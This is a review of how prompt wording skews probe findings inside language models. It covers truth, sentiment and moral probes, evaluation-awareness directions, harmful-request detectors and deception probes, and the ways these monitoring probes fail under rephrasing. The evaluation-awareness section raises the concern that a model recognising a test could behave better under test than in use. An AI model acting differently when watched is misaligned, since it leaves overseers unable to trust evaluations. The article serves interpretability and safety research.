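# How prompt wording can distort what probes find inside language models

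## What a probe measures and how wording gets in

Probing is a method for studying what a neural network represents internally. A researcher runs a language model on many texts, records the intermediate numbers it computes, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property of each text from those numbers alone. If the probe also succeeds on texts outside its training set, researchers usually conclude that the model represents the property. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the technique for neural networks in general. Researchers have since used it to look for representations of truth, sentiment, harmfulness and morality in language models, and lately for signs that a model represents whether someone is testing it.

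The method is vulnerable to how its prompts are written. Two sets of prompts that differ in moral content may also differ in politeness, or one set may consist of questions and the other of commands. High accuracy is not enough to tell which difference the probe picked up. Researchers disagree about how much this distorts the results, and their disagreement depends on details of what a probe receives as input and how its score is calculated.

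### From prompt to activations

A language model cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *LLM Inference Unveiled* (2024) outlines the standard design, in which each layer has two parts. Attention brings information into a token's vector from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, a small network, transforms each vector separately. The attention is masked, so a token receives information only from itself and the tokens before it.

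An activation is the vector for one token after one layer. OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, has 16 layers and 2,048 numbers in each activation. A prompt of twenty tokens yields 320 activations, or about 655,000 numbers.

Each layer updates the vectors it receives. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted and swapped layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models and used the results to propose four stages of processing. In their account, early layers join neighbouring tokens into words and names. The next layers build increasingly abstract features, moving from syntax towards meaning. The second half of the model turns these features into predictions of the next token, and the last layers sharpen the prediction. The researchers call their evidence tentative and the boundaries between stages fuzzy. But if early layers represent word forms and later ones represent meaning,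 even roughly, then the layer at which a property becomes readable is a hint about what sort of property it is.

### Building a probe and scoring it

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and gives one label if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. Training adjusts the weights to get as many labels right as possible. Researchers usually train a separate probe at each layer. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) did this in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, using 240 pairs of sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman" and averaging the activations over all the tokens of each sentence. The probes' mean accuracy across the layers of OLMo-2 1B reached about 95% very early in the model's training. The two sentences in each pair have the same grammar, but Reblitz-Richardson points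 out that a probe can tell them apart by the one word that differs.

The weights of a trained probe define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe's score for a text is its position along that direction. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studies such directions for six kinds of moral content. Each probe has 2,049 adjustable parameters but only 64 training sentences, so many directions fit the training data perfectly, and the fitting process does not favour the one the researcher intended. Reblitz-Richardson retrained each probe on 200 resampled versions of its training set to test whether the direction was stable. This guards against noise but not against an unintended cue present in every pair.

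A difference-of-means direction needs no fitting at all. The researcher averages the activations on prompts that have the property, averages those on a contrasting set, and subtracts:

d = mean(positive set) − mean(contrasting set)

The score of a new activation is its dot product with d. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, describes the version used for evaluation awareness, where one set of prompts announces a test and the other resembles ordinary use. In a related method that Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) survey in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, the researcher puts every text into a template that begins "Consider the amount of" and then names the concept, so a fixed instruction is part of the measurement.

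Simple algebra shows where wording ends up. Suppose that an activation is the sum of a part due to content and a part due to wording. Real activations are messier, but then

d = (difference in content) + (difference in wording)

and the second term vanishes only if the two sets have the same wording on average.

A probe's accuracy depends on where it puts the cut-off between the two labels. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, because it is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. If two positive cases score 0.9 and 0.6 and two negative ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the positive case scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect ranking, and 0 is perfect ranking in reverse. Accuracy can be much lower than AUROC when a probe ranks cases well but puts its cut-off in the wrong place.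 For example, in *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) report a probe on film reviews, a quarter of the way up the 32-layer model LLaMA-7B, with an accuracy of 0.513 and an AUROC of 0.913.

### Three measures of depth

A researcher who trains a probe at every layer gets a curve of accuracy against depth. Researchers commonly reduce this curve to one number in one of three ways. In an invented eight-layer model, the probes have accuracies of 0.52, 0.58, 0.71, 0.84, 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.90.

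The onset is the first layer where accuracy reaches a chosen threshold. Reblitz-Richardson uses 0.6, ten points above guessing, which gives layer 3 on the invented curve. The peak is the layer with the highest accuracy, here layer 7. The levelling-off point is the layer from which accuracy stops changing by more than a chosen amount between layers. With a limit of 3%, that is layer 6. On the same curve, these three measures place the property at 38%, 88% and 75% of the model's depth respectively.

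Each choice has drawbacks. The onset moves with the threshold. The peak is a maximum over many noisy estimates, which *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) gives as a reason to prefer the onset. On a curve with a flat top, the highest-scoring layer can also be close to arbitrary. Jin and colleagues call the point where the curve levels off the "converging point" and define it with the 3% rule. Their formula, as printed, selects the last layer that meets the rule, which would be the final layer on any curve that stays flat to the end, but their discussion treats the converging point as the layer where the plateau begins.

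Jin and colleagues used these curves to argue that language models acquire simple concepts in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers, an idea they named Concept Depth. They trained probes at every layer of nine models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families, using nine datasets of questions with two possible answers about facts, emotions and reasoning. In LLaMA-7B, accuracy on statements that place a city in a country rose from 0.487 at the first layer to 0.930 a quarter of the way up and 0.997 halfway. On StrategyQA, whose questions take several steps of reasoning, accuracy reached 0.740 halfway and fell to 0.670 by the last layer. They also found that accuracy tends to level off earlier in the larger models of a family.

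The curves are real, but the evidence for ordering the datasets by complexity is weaker than it looks. Jin and colleagues sorted the datasets into easy and complex partly by the shape of the probe curves, which makes the argument partly circular. They also had an independent measure of difficulty, the share of questions that three chat models answered correctly. By that measure, CommonClaim (everyday factual claims) and Sarcasm (news headlines) are among the three hardest of the nine datasets, yet Jin and colleagues classed both as easy.

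Probe accuracy on CommonClaim hardly changes with depth. In Gemma-7B it rises from 0.737 at the first layer to 0.750 halfway up, which Jin and colleagues interpret as early understanding. Over the same layers, however, AUROC rises from 0.609 to 0.747. The likely explanation is that most statements in the dataset carry the same label, so a first-layer probe can score 0.737 by almost always predicting that label, even if it extracts little information from the activations.

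### One request in four wordings

In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) apply terms from linguistics to prompts. They distinguish what a sentence is about from what the speaker does by saying it, such as asserting, requesting or promising. The four sentences below, which follow their examples, all request the same translation.

| Wording | Sentence mood | What softens the request |
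|---|---|---|
| Translate the song. | command | nothing |
| Translate the song, please. | command | the word "please" |
| Can you translate this song? | question | the question form |
| I need this song translated. | statement | the speaker states a wish and leaves the request to inference |

Sentence mood is whether a sentence is grammatically a statement, a question or a command. A politeness marker is a word or construction that softens a request, such as "please" or "can you". Pragmatic cue is the wider term for any feature of wording that signals what the speaker is doing or wants beyond the literal content. A sentence's mood and purpose can easily differ. The third sentence has the form of a question about ability, but almost everyone would take it as a request.

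In ordinary use, wording also varies with what people want. Šekrst and Karlić coded 1,000 English prompts from 2023 and 1,000 from 2025, all from ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. Questions that seek information made up about a third of requests in both years. Commands fell from 34.1% to 28.0%, and requests with politeness markers or similar courtesies fell from 16.2% to 10.9%. Shared conversations may not be typical of private ones, so the exact shares matter less than the pattern that people who want a fact tend to ask a question, while people who want a job done use a command, a hint or a fragment. In prompts collected from real users, grammatical mood will therefore be correlated with content.

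In prompts that researchers write, the wording can also vary along with the concept being tested. Jin and colleagues put only a short command before the city statements: "Judge the statement is True or False." Their sarcasm prompt asks for help, explains what sarcasm is, and ends with a question and "Please answer Yes or No." The StrategyQA prompt contains a whole worked example. Within any one dataset both classes get the same wording, so the wording cannot produce the accuracy by itself. It can still shift the layer at which accuracy rises, which is the basis for comparing simple and complex concepts. Jin and colleagues' own robustness test supports this. When they put a meaningless "aaa" or "bbb" in front of each prompt, accuracy in Gemma-2B levelled off at a later layer.

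### Three routes from wording to reading

Wording affects a probe most directly through the prompts that define it. If the positive prompts are politer than the negative ones, politeness becomes part of the direction, as the algebra above shows. Noël observes that "a prompt that announces an evaluation" could describe many different prompts, and that the method has no rule for choosing among them. The wording the researcher picks becomes part of the direction, but readers can't detect this from the published score.

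Wording can also affect a probe's results through the choice of token. Many studies read the activation at the last token of the prompt, because masked attention lets that token draw on everything before it. But that token is usually a question mark in a question, and may be a full stop or the word "please" in a command. In the earliest layers, an activation consists largely of its own token's embedding, so a probe there could distinguish questions from commands by punctuation alone.

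The order of the instruction and the text also matters. An instruction placed before a text can alter the activations of every token in the text. If the instruction comes after the text, it can't alter those activations, but the last token of the prompt is then part of the instruction. Jin and colleagues use both orders, putting the command before the city statements and after the film reviews.

What a probe finds can depend heavily on which token it reads. In the models studied in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), activations at the last token of the user's instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, in the fixed text that chat software adds after each message, they grouped by whether the model refused.

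The last way wording can affect a probe is through averaging. Reblitz-Richardson and Noël both average activations over the tokens of a text, which avoids dependence on a single token but includes every token in the result. If a prompt has twelve tokens of instruction and eight of content, the instruction supplies 60% of the average. A probe that compares two instructions over identical content would then mostly measure the instructions. *Don't Ask* (2026) keeps the instructions out of the average. The researchers had a model respond under an instruction such as "Please respond in the happiest way possible", deleted the instruction, and averaged the probe's score over only the tokens of the response. The response still has whatever tone the instruction gave it.

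### Swapping the wordings

Suppose a researcher wants a probe for moral content and writes a hundred moral prompts, all phrased as polite questions, such as "Could you tell me whether Anna was wrong to lie to her brother?" The hundred non-moral prompts are all commands, such as "State the boiling point of water." The probe scores 100% on these prompts. It also scores 100% on held-out prompts, because they pair content with grammatical mood in the same way.

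Now the researcher swaps the wordings. The moral prompts become commands ("Say whether Anna was wrong to lie to her brother") and the non-moral ones become polite questions ("Could you tell me the boiling point of water?"). The researcher keeps the probe frozen, which means applying it without retraining. A probe of content still scores 100%, but a probe of mood scores 0% because each mood now goes with the opposite label. Retraining on the swapped prompts would spoil the test, because a new probe could reach 100% by learning the reversed pairing of mood and label.

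A probe that responds to both content and mood is harder to spot. Let its score be a × content + b × mood, where content is +1 for moral prompts and −1 for the others, mood is +1 for polite questions and −1 for commands, and both weights are positive. On the original prompts, the two groups score a + b and −(a + b). After the swap, they score a − b and −(a − b), so accuracy is 100% if a is larger than b and 0% if it is smaller. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the probe still scores 100%, although mood supplies two fifths of the weight. The effect of mood shows only in the distance between the groups, which shrinks from 2.0 to 0.4. Real activations are noisy, so a gap this narrow would lower accuracy somewhat. Researchers can estimate both weights if the prompts include every combination of content and mood from the start.

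The choice of score can hide a probe's total failure. After the swap, the content probe's AUROC stays at 1, while the mood probe's drops to 0. But Noël describes the usual statistic in work on evaluation awareness as the largest absolute difference between AUROC and 0.5 at any layer. By that measure, both probes score 0.5, the maximum, before and after the swap.

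## First view: a probe reading belongs largely to its prompt

Researchers hold roughly three views of how badly wording distorts probe results. The most sceptical is that a probe reading mostly reflects how the researcher phrased the prompts, and only to a small extent the model or the concept. The evidence comes from probes for truth, awareness of being tested, harmful requests and deception.

### Probes trained without labels

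In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to train a probe to find which statements a model represents as true, without labelling any statement true or false. They append "Yes" and then "No" to each question and run the model on both versions. The probe converts the two activations into probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, that each answer is true. Training penalises pairs that don't add up to one, and pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. The researchers hoped that few properties other than truth would meet both conditions.

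Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the question can meet the training conditions. For example, a probe could track whether the question contains the letter "q", with p⁺ equal to 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and p⁻ equal to 1 − p⁺. The two values always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so there is no penalty. The training objective therefore doesn't favour truth over the letter "q". In practice, the probe tends to pick up whatever is most prominent in the activations, and the prompt can change what that is.

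Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy in classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the probes sorted the prompts by the added word instead. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice on whether the review was positive or negative, and the probes predicted her opinion. The researchers also compared three plausible templates for a set of factual questions. Accuracy was higher with the two that asked for a literal reading, although the differences were less systematic in other models.

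Probes trained with correct labels did well in all these experiments. The failures therefore show what can happen when nothing in the training ties a probe to the intended concept. Labels only partly prevent this problem for a difference-of-means direction, which also picks up differences in wording.

### The dispute over awareness of tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, worries safety researchers because a model that recognises a test could behave better during it than afterwards. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues looked for this ability in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). Their preferred probe is a difference-of-means direction built from questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", each followed once by "Yes" and once by "No". The probe reached an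 AUROC of 0.816 on a separate set of prompts labelled as tests or ordinary use.

Nguyen and colleagues also built directions from other contrasting prompts. On the same model and scoring set, the best AUROC from each of six constructions ranged from 0.642 to 0.829. The highest came from a direction built on the scoring set itself. The choice of prompts clearly affected the score, but they studied only one model.

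Later researchers did compare models. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tested 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that the score rises with model size. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 other models and did not find this pattern. In the Gemma 2 family, the best AUROC fell from 0.756 in the 2-billion-parameter model to 0.586 in the 27-billion-parameter model.

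### Thirty-six wrappers around the same tasks

Noël asked whether the choice of prompt could produce both results. He wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary deployment, then paired each evaluation framing with each deployment framing to make 36 pairs, which he calls wrappers. He put the same task texts, byte for byte, inside every wrapper. For each model and wrapper he computed a difference-of-means direction and scored it on the same 400 labelled prompts.

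Three of the wrappers use the same evaluation framing, a statement to the model that an oversight team is watching the session live, and differ only in their deployment framing. The table gives their scores on four sizes of Qwen2.5. Each score is the largest distance between AUROC and 0.5 at any layer. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
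|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher using the first framing would report that awareness grows with model size, while one using the third would report that it shrinks. Across all 36 wrappers, 21 correlations are positive and 15 negative, and they range from −0.99 to +0.94. These correlations can make the changes in the scores look larger than they are, because a correlation on four points measures how well the points fit a line, not how steep the line is. In the third row, the whole decline happens between the two smallest models.

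Noël also compared the directions in ten models from four families. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Two directions built from the same wrapper but different task texts had a cosine of 0.9995, while two built from different wrappers had a cosine of 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. The gap remained when he used only the last token of each prompt, so it isn't only a result of averaging over tokens that come mostly from the wrapper.

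The first of these cosines is not very surprising. Both halves of a wrapper contain the same tasks, so most of what the tasks contribute cancels in the subtraction and the difference between the framings remains. A single task text was enough to recover a wrapper's direction at a cosine of 0.9925, while a single one of Manek's contrast pairs, whose questions vary, gave only 0.138. The second cosine is more informative. Unrelated directions in a space of a thousand or more dimensions usually have a cosine close to zero, so different wrappers have something in common. Noël estimates that 27.3% of the variance in direction is common to all wrappers, while 39.9% is specific to the evaluation framing and 31.5% to the deployment framing. The common part could be a representation of being tested or vocabulary that all the evaluation framings use.

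### How much of the score belongs to the model

Scores can vary because models differ, because wrappers differ, or because a wrapper affects some models differently from others. The last case is called an interaction. For example, model A might score 0.2 with the first wrapper and 0.1 with the second, while model B scores 0.1 with the first and 0.2 with the second. The two models have the same average, and so do the two wrappers, but which model scores higher depends on the wrapper.

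On the four Qwen2.5 models, Noël attributes 0.8% of the variance in scores to the model. The interaction between wrapper and model is 13.4 times as large as the interaction between scoring prompt and model, so adding more scoring prompts would hardly help. The top-ranked model also changes with the wrapper. The smallest model scores highest under 11 of the 36 wrappers and the largest under 14, whereas a random ranking would put each first about nine times.

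A probe reading can also depend on details that published methods leave out and that nobody would think of as wording. Noël wrote 12 versions of the scoring procedure, all consistent with the published description. They differed in, for example, which layers they included and whether they cut long prompts short. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance in one analysis, more than any other source. At one point in the project, a change in how a file encoded line breaks reversed the sign of a main result.

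The 0.8% figure depends on which models and wrappers Noël tested. He used four models from one family, which leaves three degrees of freedom for estimating how much models differ. Four similar models and 36 deliberately varied wrappers will also give the model a smaller share than diverse models and a few similar wrappers would. When he repeated the experiment, the model's share was 3.2% for six Qwen3 models and 13.1% for four OLMo-2 models. For OLMo-2, 83% of the wrappers gave a positive correlation with size, so researchers using one wrapper each would usually agree on the sign. In every family, however, the interaction between wrapper and model had a larger share than the model alone.

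The score itself may add to the instability. A reversed ranking scores as high as a correct one, and the maximum may come from an early layer in one model and a late layer in another. The cosines are the more reliable part of Noël's evidence because they don't depend on this score and they cover more models.

### Could the reversals be chance?

With only four models, a correlation can easily take either sign by chance. Suppose that wording had no effect and each wrapper's correlation was equally likely to be positive or negative. The six wrappers that share an evaluation framing would all have the same sign with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. Both signs would therefore appear for any one framing about 97% of the time, and for all six framings about 83% of the time. Noël found both signs for all six on Qwen2.5, but chance alone would probably have given the same result.

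He answers this with a split-half check. He divided the scoring prompts into two halves, recalculated the slope of score against size for every wrapper on each half, and repeated this for 20 different divisions. If the slopes were noise from the particular scoring prompts, a wrapper's slope on one half would not predict its slope on the other. In fact the two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.776. Half a set gives noisier estimates than a full one, and the standard Spearman–Brown correction for this gives

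2 × 0.776 / (1 + 0.776) = 0.874

The corrected values for Qwen3 and OLMo-2 are similar. Noël also discloses that he first judged the question by how often the signs agreed, and that this measure did not meet the threshold he had set. After seeing the data, he changed the criterion and got the opposite verdict. The final version relies only on the correlation of the slopes, with its original threshold.

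The check rules out one kind of noise but not another, because both halves use the same four models. If the 3-billion-parameter model responds strongly to a particular framing, it will do so in both halves, and the slope will reproduce even if size has nothing to do with it. The check does establish that the wrapper reliably changes how these models compare with each other. That is enough to undermine a comparison based on a single wrapper, but not to show that each wrapper has its own scaling trend that would extend to new models.

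### From the wrappers to the published dispute

Noël attributes the disagreement between the two published studies to their wrappers, because both results fall within the range he found across his 36 wrappers. This goes further than his evidence allows. Chaudhary and colleagues took their contrast set of 203 pairs from Nguyen and colleagues, and Manek followed the same method with what appears to be the same set, so different contrast wording can hardly explain why the results differ. The difference more likely comes from the models they tested. Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen out of their main analysis because its scores did not follow the trend, while six of Manek's 11 models are Qwen models.

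The formatting around the contrast pairs may still have affected the results. Chaudhary and colleagues tried three chat templates on one model, GPT-OSS-20B, and the default gave a much higher peak score than the other two. But Noël also reports a result that supports their finding. After he subtracted his estimate of how much a score gains from picking the best of many layers, their correlation between score and size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561.

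The wrappers also differ in more than phrasing. An agent in the middle of a job and a private chat are different situations, and a model that represented them perfectly would have different activations for each. Noël's experiment shows that the direction depends on the prompt, but not how much of this comes from style and how much from what the prompt describes. He limits his conclusion accordingly, calling it "a claim about an estimator, not about whether models represent being evaluated". Models may well have a stable representation of being tested that a direction from a single wrapper captures poorly.

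### Harmless requests that look harmful

Safety researchers also use probes to detect harmful requests, where the evidence that probes respond to phrasing is more direct. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from ordinary instructions, using the last token at the last layer. The probes reached at least 98% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same datasets. On harmful prompts from other datasets, accuracy was usually below 50% and sometimes close to zero.

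To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct label for the new prompt is harmless. Across three models and four datasets of harmful prompts, accuracy fell from about 99% on the originals to between 8% and 37% on the cleaned versions. In other words, the probes classified most of the requests for bread as harmful. (A caption in the paper describes this as maintaining high accuracy, which contradicts the numbers.)

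Wang and colleagues identify two patterns behind these errors. The first is instructional phrasing. When GPT-4o reworded the cleaned prompts but kept their harmless meaning, accuracy rose again to between 83% and 100%. However, a probe that classified every reworded prompt as harmless would do just as well, and the test had no reworded harmful prompts to reveal this. The second pattern is trigger words. On safe questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process", the probes raised false alarms in 40–80% of cases. A simple classifier that uses only words and short phrases was also nearly as accurate as the probes on the original datasets, which shows that a classifier can do well on them without understanding harm.

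However, when asked directly whether prompts from four of the datasets were safe, the models themselves answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. The probes probably failed because phrasing and harm went together in their training data. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Devbunova with a similar result for evaluation awareness. Ordinary probes mostly tracked prompt format, but probes trained on data that separated format from context recovered a real signal.

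### Instructions to lie

Deception probes depend similarly on their instructions. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. In each training pair, the model's response is the same factual statement, given once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive. The researchers varied the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the tokens and the layer, then tested the probes on separate examples of deception. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while layer explained 2.7% and the set of facts 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. Layer's share is small partly because the Gemma probes covered only layers 20, 25 and 31.

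Natarajan and colleagues argue that deception comes in several kinds and that different instructions produce probes for different kinds, so they don't regard this as an artefact. On one set of lies told under pressure, a probe built from generic instructions had an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing, while one built from instructions about dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697. They picked the better probe after seeing the results, which inflates its score, but it makes sense that instructions about pressure would suit this dataset. On this reading, much of the probes' apparent sensitivity to phrasing comes from differences in what the instructions mean.

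Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, provides evidence that training probes on more varied styles can remove much of their sensitivity to style. Probes on Gemma 3 models had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on plain text but failed when the model wrote in styles such as slang or sarcasm. In the largest model, they did no better than guessing. Kumar then added four styles to the training data and tested the probes on four others. The mean AUROC rose to 0.979 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 in the 27-billion-parameter model. The activations evidently contained a signal that holds across styles, but the original training prompts were too uniform for the probes to isolate it.

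It is less clear that this signal is deception. All of Kumar's deceptive examples come from instructions to lie, and the model still answered correctly in 29–41% of those in the main dataset. The probe detected these failed lies as reliably as the successful ones, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998 in the 4-billion-parameter model. Kumar accepts that the probe may be detecting an intention to deceive, or simply the instruction to lie in the prompt.

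## Second view: content is encoded steadily and wording acts on the answer

A more optimistic view is that a model encodes the content of a text in much the same way however the prompt is phrased, and that the phrasing mainly affects how the model turns this content into an answer. For example, adding "Is this review positive?" or "Name the sentiment of this review" to a film review would leave nearly the same information about the review in the activations, even if one wording gets much better answers. A well-placed probe would then be a steadier guide to what the model represents than its answers are.

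### Probes on the text and on the answer

Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, compared activations at the tokens of the text being judged with those at the tokens of the model's answer. They used five yes-or-no tasks with 5,000 items each. In these tasks, the model judges whether a text is grammatical, contains a stereotype, reasons coherently, fits common knowledge, or draws the right conclusion from a short story. One common-knowledge item describes Ali as 35 years older than Wei, then as either Wei's parent or Wei's child.

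In their main experiments, Waldis and colleagues used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama-3.1, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. They put the instruction before the text, put it after the text, or replaced it with four solved examples. They then trained linear probes at every layer to predict the correct answer. Between the three arrangements, probe accuracy varied by at most ±0.7 percentage points at the text tokens and by up to ±2.2 points at the answer tokens.

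The models' answers were less stable. Average accuracy changed little, from about 63% with the instruction last to 66% with it first, but the models gave the same answer under all three arrangements on only 48% of items. Answer accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.62 with probe accuracy at the answer tokens and −0.15 with probe accuracy at the text tokens.

These two correlations probably exaggerate the contrast. Each answer is a single token, "yes" or "no", so a probe that reads the activation at that token can partly pick up the word the model has just produced. Probe and answer agreed most closely in the earliest layers, which fits this explanation. The −0.15 also comes from averages that mix tasks and models. When Waldis and colleagues compared individual items within each task, the correlation at the text tokens was positive in all five tasks, between 0.15 and 0.37. The correlation at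 the answer tokens was still higher in every task, but the text activations are clearly related to the answers.

The effects of instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, fit the same pattern. This training barely changed probe accuracy at the text tokens but substantially raised it at the answer tokens.

### Cutting off the instruction

In prompts with the instruction first, Waldis and colleagues also blocked the attention that carries information from the instruction to later tokens. In one version they blocked it only for the text tokens, and in the other they blocked it for all tokens after the instruction.

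| Tokens cut off from the instruction | Accuracy of answers | Probe accuracy, text tokens | Probe accuracy, answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | −4.0 points | −0.8 points | not given as an average |
| Everything after the instruction | −58.0 points | −0.8 points | −3.0 points |

The first row is the better evidence. The models judged the texts almost as well when no information from the instruction reached the text tokens, as long as it could still reach the answer.

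The 58-point drop is harder to interpret. Accuracy fell from about 66% to about 8%, far below the 50% that random yes-or-no answers would score, so the models must mostly have stopped answering yes or no. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that the block also removes the request for that format, and they treat the 58 points as an upper limit on the loss of task information. The matching 0.8-point drops are not independent confirmation either, because the text tokens lose the same connection in both versions.

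The averages also hide differences between tasks. Blocking attention from the instruction to the text reduced accuracy by 13 points on the grammar task and raised it by 6 points on the stories. On the grammar task, the instruction therefore affected the answer by changing how the models processed the text. Probe accuracy at the text tokens still fell by no more than about 2 points, so a stable probe score doesn't guarantee that processing is unchanged.

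### Reversing what "yes" means

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, looked for where in the network the effect of the instruction appears. Each of their main prompts contains a question, a proposed answer, and then an instruction such as "Is the proposed answer correct? Answer Yes or No." They took the activation just before the model replies and computed a difference-of-means direction between correct and incorrect proposed answers. They then applied this direction, unchanged, under other instructions. The main results are averages over 14 pairings of a model with a question set, using four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

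Changing the symbols for the reply made little difference. When the model had to reply with a letter or a sentence, the frozen direction scored, on average, within 0.009 AUROC of a direction refitted to that format. But AUROC at the last layer fell sharply when the meaning of the reply changed. It dropped from 0.815 to 0.650 with the question "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", and to 0.640 when the instruction made "No" the reply for a correct answer.

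A likely explanation is that the last layer must encode the word the model is about to produce. Under the ordinary question, correct answers go with "Yes", so the direction picks up the upcoming word as well as the judgment. Negating the question pairs correct answers with "No" instead. For Qwen2.5-14B on trivia questions, the frozen direction's AUROC fell from 0.859 to 0.174, close to a complete reversal, while the model's own replies were as good as before, with an AUROC of 0.853 compared with 0.855.

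The problem had not yet appeared halfway through the layers. Jang and colleagues fitted a direction at each depth under the ordinary question, then froze it. The table gives the AUROC for these directions, and the last column shows the AUROC after a correction to the probe.

| Depth | Ordinary question | "No" means correct | Negated question | Negated question, corrected probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
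| 25% | 0.699 | 0.700 | 0.699 | 0.702 |
| 50% | 0.786 | 0.781 | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| 75% | 0.818 | 0.756 | 0.756 | 0.818 |
| 90% | 0.813 | 0.648 | 0.632 | 0.811 |
| Last layer | 0.815 | 0.640 | 0.650 | 0.802 |

To build the correction, Jang and colleagues subtracted the activations for the same input under two different instructions. The input is identical, so the difference comes from the instruction. They repeated this for many inputs and found that the differences lie mostly along a few directions, typically eight, which they call the expression subspace. If the columns of a matrix E are these directions, at right angles and of unit length, then the corrected version of a probe direction w is

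w′ = w − EEᵀw

This removes the part of w that lies in the subspace. Finding E requires no labels of correct and incorrect answers, although fitting w does. Jang and colleagues estimated E from negated questions in two other tasks, without using the negated correctness question or the reversed labels. The correction still brought AUROC on the negated correctness question to 0.802, almost the same as the 0.805 of a refitted direction. On the other two tasks, it raised AUROC under negation from 0.504 to 0.827 for whether one statement follows from another, and from 0.480 to 0.891 for whether a response is safe. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect.

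They then fitted a direction to the model's own yes-or-no replies instead of the correct labels. Sometimes a model contradicted itself, for instance by answering "Yes" to both "Is it correct?" and "Is it incorrect?" In these cases, the corrected probe, applied under the negated question, still predicted the model's reply to the ordinary question with an AUROC of 0.953. This is good evidence that a probe can still recover a model's judgment when the model's reply contradicts it.

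One result from the same experiments fits this view less well. Jang and colleagues fitted a direction at the last token of the proposed answer, before the prompt asked about correctness, and it had an AUROC of 0.741. A direction refitted after the question reached 0.812. The question apparently leads the model to work out part of the judgment as well as to report it. The direction also changes, since the earlier one scored only 0.703 when applied after the question.

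### Prompts that leave the task unstated

Some prompts fail because they contain no instruction. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared ten minimal prompts, which give the text with no instruction, with ten that name the task and the possible labels. They tested three sizes of LLaMA model on film reviews, news topics and multiple-choice exam questions.

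On film reviews, the base version of LLaMA-3.1 8B wrote the correct label 4.1% of the time under minimal prompts and 72.7% under full instructions. Much of this gap comes from output format. When Pecher and colleagues ignored the written answer and checked only whether "positive" or "negative" had the higher probability as the next word, accuracy was 69.2% with minimal prompts and 85.4% with full instructions. Probes refitted for each prompt did well in the middle layers with both kinds of prompt, and only slightly better with full instructions. The sentiment was evidently available in the activations even when the model didn't state it.

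The exam questions are an exception. In LLaMA-3.1, probe accuracy in the middle layers was significantly higher with full instructions. This makes sense if a model can recognise sentiment without a request but is less likely to work out the answer to an exam question without one.

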